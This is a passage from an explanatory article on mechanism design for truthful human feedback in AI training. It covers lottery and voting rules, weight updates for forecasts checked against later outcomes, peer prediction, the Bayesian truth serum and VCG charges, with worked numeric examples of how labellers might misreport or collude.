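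If the first answer always has one more unit of explanation than the second and the agent gives it 80% of the time, the impact on explanation is 0.3. A user with a weight of 2 gains 0.6 compared with an agent that chooses between them at random, and a user with a weight of −1 loses 0.3.

One family of rules settles each request by a vote that records only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating doesn't help. In another version, a lottery with fixed odds picks one person for each request, and the agent gives the answer that person prefers. The person picked can only hurt themselves by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that answers with some randomness can match the lottery's average effect, or come as close as developers like, so nobody has to train a model for each user.

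These rules can still be unfair to a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 90 users gain 1 point each when the agent leaves out a safety warning, and ten lose 50 points each. Leaving it out lowers the users' total by 410 points, yet the lottery leaves it out 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly the lottery can do by this measure.

The losses were limited on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, with 2,387 annotators, the lottery still left some people worse off than random answers would have, as did ordinary training and a rule that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested rules that set a floor under everyone's welfare, which prevented such harm but somewhat lowered average welfare. However, a floor gives extra weight to anyone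 who would fall below it, so people have a new reason to overstate their losses.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary preference training is strategyproof under certain conditions. This seems to contradict the result about the Borda count, but the two results differ in how the system uses the scores. In the example with three layouts, the false choices for charts lower the summary's score, which helps the people who want workings if the system picks the highest-scoring layout. If the system instead faces one pair at a time and answers as a randomly chosen labeller would, the same lie only makes it more likely to show them charts. Training that pushes an agent hard towards the highest-scoring answers is closer to picking the highest-scoring layout.

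The proof also assumes that labellers always choose what they prefer and that the training requests resemble those the agent will later handle. Unlike Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues do not address how to estimate preferences from noisy choices.

### When the truth comes out later

The median suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If four people guess and one knows the answer, the median may follow the guessers for ever. Hao and Duan, writing in May 2026, therefore designed a rule for reports that the system can check later. In their main example, drivers estimate the chance that a road is congested, and road sensors later show whether it was. The combined estimates train a language model that gives traffic information. After each round, the system updates each driver's weight:

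new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error)

The squared error is the square of the gap between the driver's estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the road was congested and 0 if not. The step size α controls how fast weights fall. If a driver believes there is a 60% chance of congestion, reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Reporting 0.8 gives 0.28, and reporting 1 gives 0.40. The honest estimate always has the lowest expected error, so drivers who want a high weight should report it.

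A less careful rule can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan describe one that gives a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for an error up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the same driver can raise their expected weight from 0.3 to 0.6 by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6. Hao and Duan also prove that weighting schemes like Dawid and Skene's are not truthful, because people can look more reliable by siding with the majority.

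With truthful reports, the system's total squared error over T rounds exceeds that of the best of N drivers by at most 3√(T × ln N / 2). For ten drivers, this bound averages about 0.32 per round after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. At one round a week, 100 rounds would take about two years, and the bound would still guarantee very little, since always reporting 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25 per round. Real performance may be much better than the bound.

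For a spreadsheet agent, this rule could work for questions such as whether an invoice will turn out to be a duplicate. It doesn't apply to how much explanation people want, because no later event shows who was right. It also assumes that people care about how much weight their feedback gets, or a payment linked to that weight, and not about the answer itself. A café owner, for example, might accept less influence in exchange for an answer that sends traffic past the café.

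### Paying people to be honest

When nobody can check the answer later, a system can pay people according to what others report. The simplest version pays a bonus when two raters agree, but that discourages people from reporting unusual observations. Suppose 10% of sheets are faulty and each rater judges a sheet correctly 80% of the time. A rater who sees a fault should expect only a 38% chance that another rater will see one too, so calling the sheet good is more likely to earn the bonus.

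Peer prediction corrects this by turning each report into a forecast of what another rater will say. If the first rater reports a fault, the system forecasts a 38% chance that the other will too. If the first rater reports none, it forecasts 22%. It then pays the first rater more the smaller the forecast's squared error. A rater who saw a fault believes that 38% is right, and so earns most, on average, by reporting the fault. The method requires the system to know how common faults are and how accurate the raters are, and it relies on the other raters being honest. If they all agree in advance to call every sheet good, a truthful rater loses money.

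The Bayesian truth serum works without these rates. Each person gives an answer and guesses how many others will give each answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn points. Suppose 30% of users say they dislike the charts, while the typical prediction was 20%. That answer earns ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41 points, and the opposite answer earns ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13. People also earn points separately for accurate predictions. They can expect to score best by answering honestly, because they treat their own opinion as evidence about others and so expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. This works best in a large group whose members start from similar assumptions.

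Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rules work differently, by charging people for the effect of their report on everyone else:

charge = best total for the others without this person − total for the others under the chosen option

Suppose Ann values a new version of the agent at $30, and her colleagues together value keeping the old one at $25. The system chooses the new version and charges Ann $25, which leaves her $5 better off. If the new version were worth only $20 to her, she could still get it chosen by claiming $30, but she would pay $25 and end up $5 worse off.

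*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) adapts this rule to people who can't put a price on their preferences. One intended use is a local electricity grid that asks households to change when they run their heating or do laundry. Each household chooses between pairs of options, and the system uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each option's cost to the household. As the number of choices per household, K, grows, the gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. The method assumes that money can compensate people for any result, which is more plausible for delayed laundry than for an agent that hides safety warnings.

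Charges don't protect against people who lie together. Suppose Ann and Dan each value the new version at $5, while their colleagues value the old one at $25 in total. If Ann and Dan each claim $40, the new version wins. Neither pays anything, because the other's $40 claim alone would have outweighed the colleagues' $25. One person with two accounts could do the same.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews attempts to train neural networks to learn such rules by searching for profitable lies and penalising the network for each one found. A weak search can miss the most profitable lies, so a rule that seemed safe in training may fail against someone who searches harder.

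Payments for honest reports also stop working when the outcome is worth more to someone than the money. Lying pays if

chance of changing the result × value of the change > payment lost

Suppose a rater who gives a false rating loses 20 cents in expected bonus. If an employee would gain $50 from a different result and a false rating has a 0.1% chance of producing it, the expected gain is 5 cents, so the employee is better off being honest. A firm that sells a spreadsheet add-in might gain $10,000 if the agent recommends it. With the same 0.1% chance, a false rating is worth $10 to the firm, so the bonus would have to be fifty times larger to keep it honest.

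A VCG rule would count the firm's $10,000, so the firm could outbid the staff and get its add-in recommended while reporting its true value.
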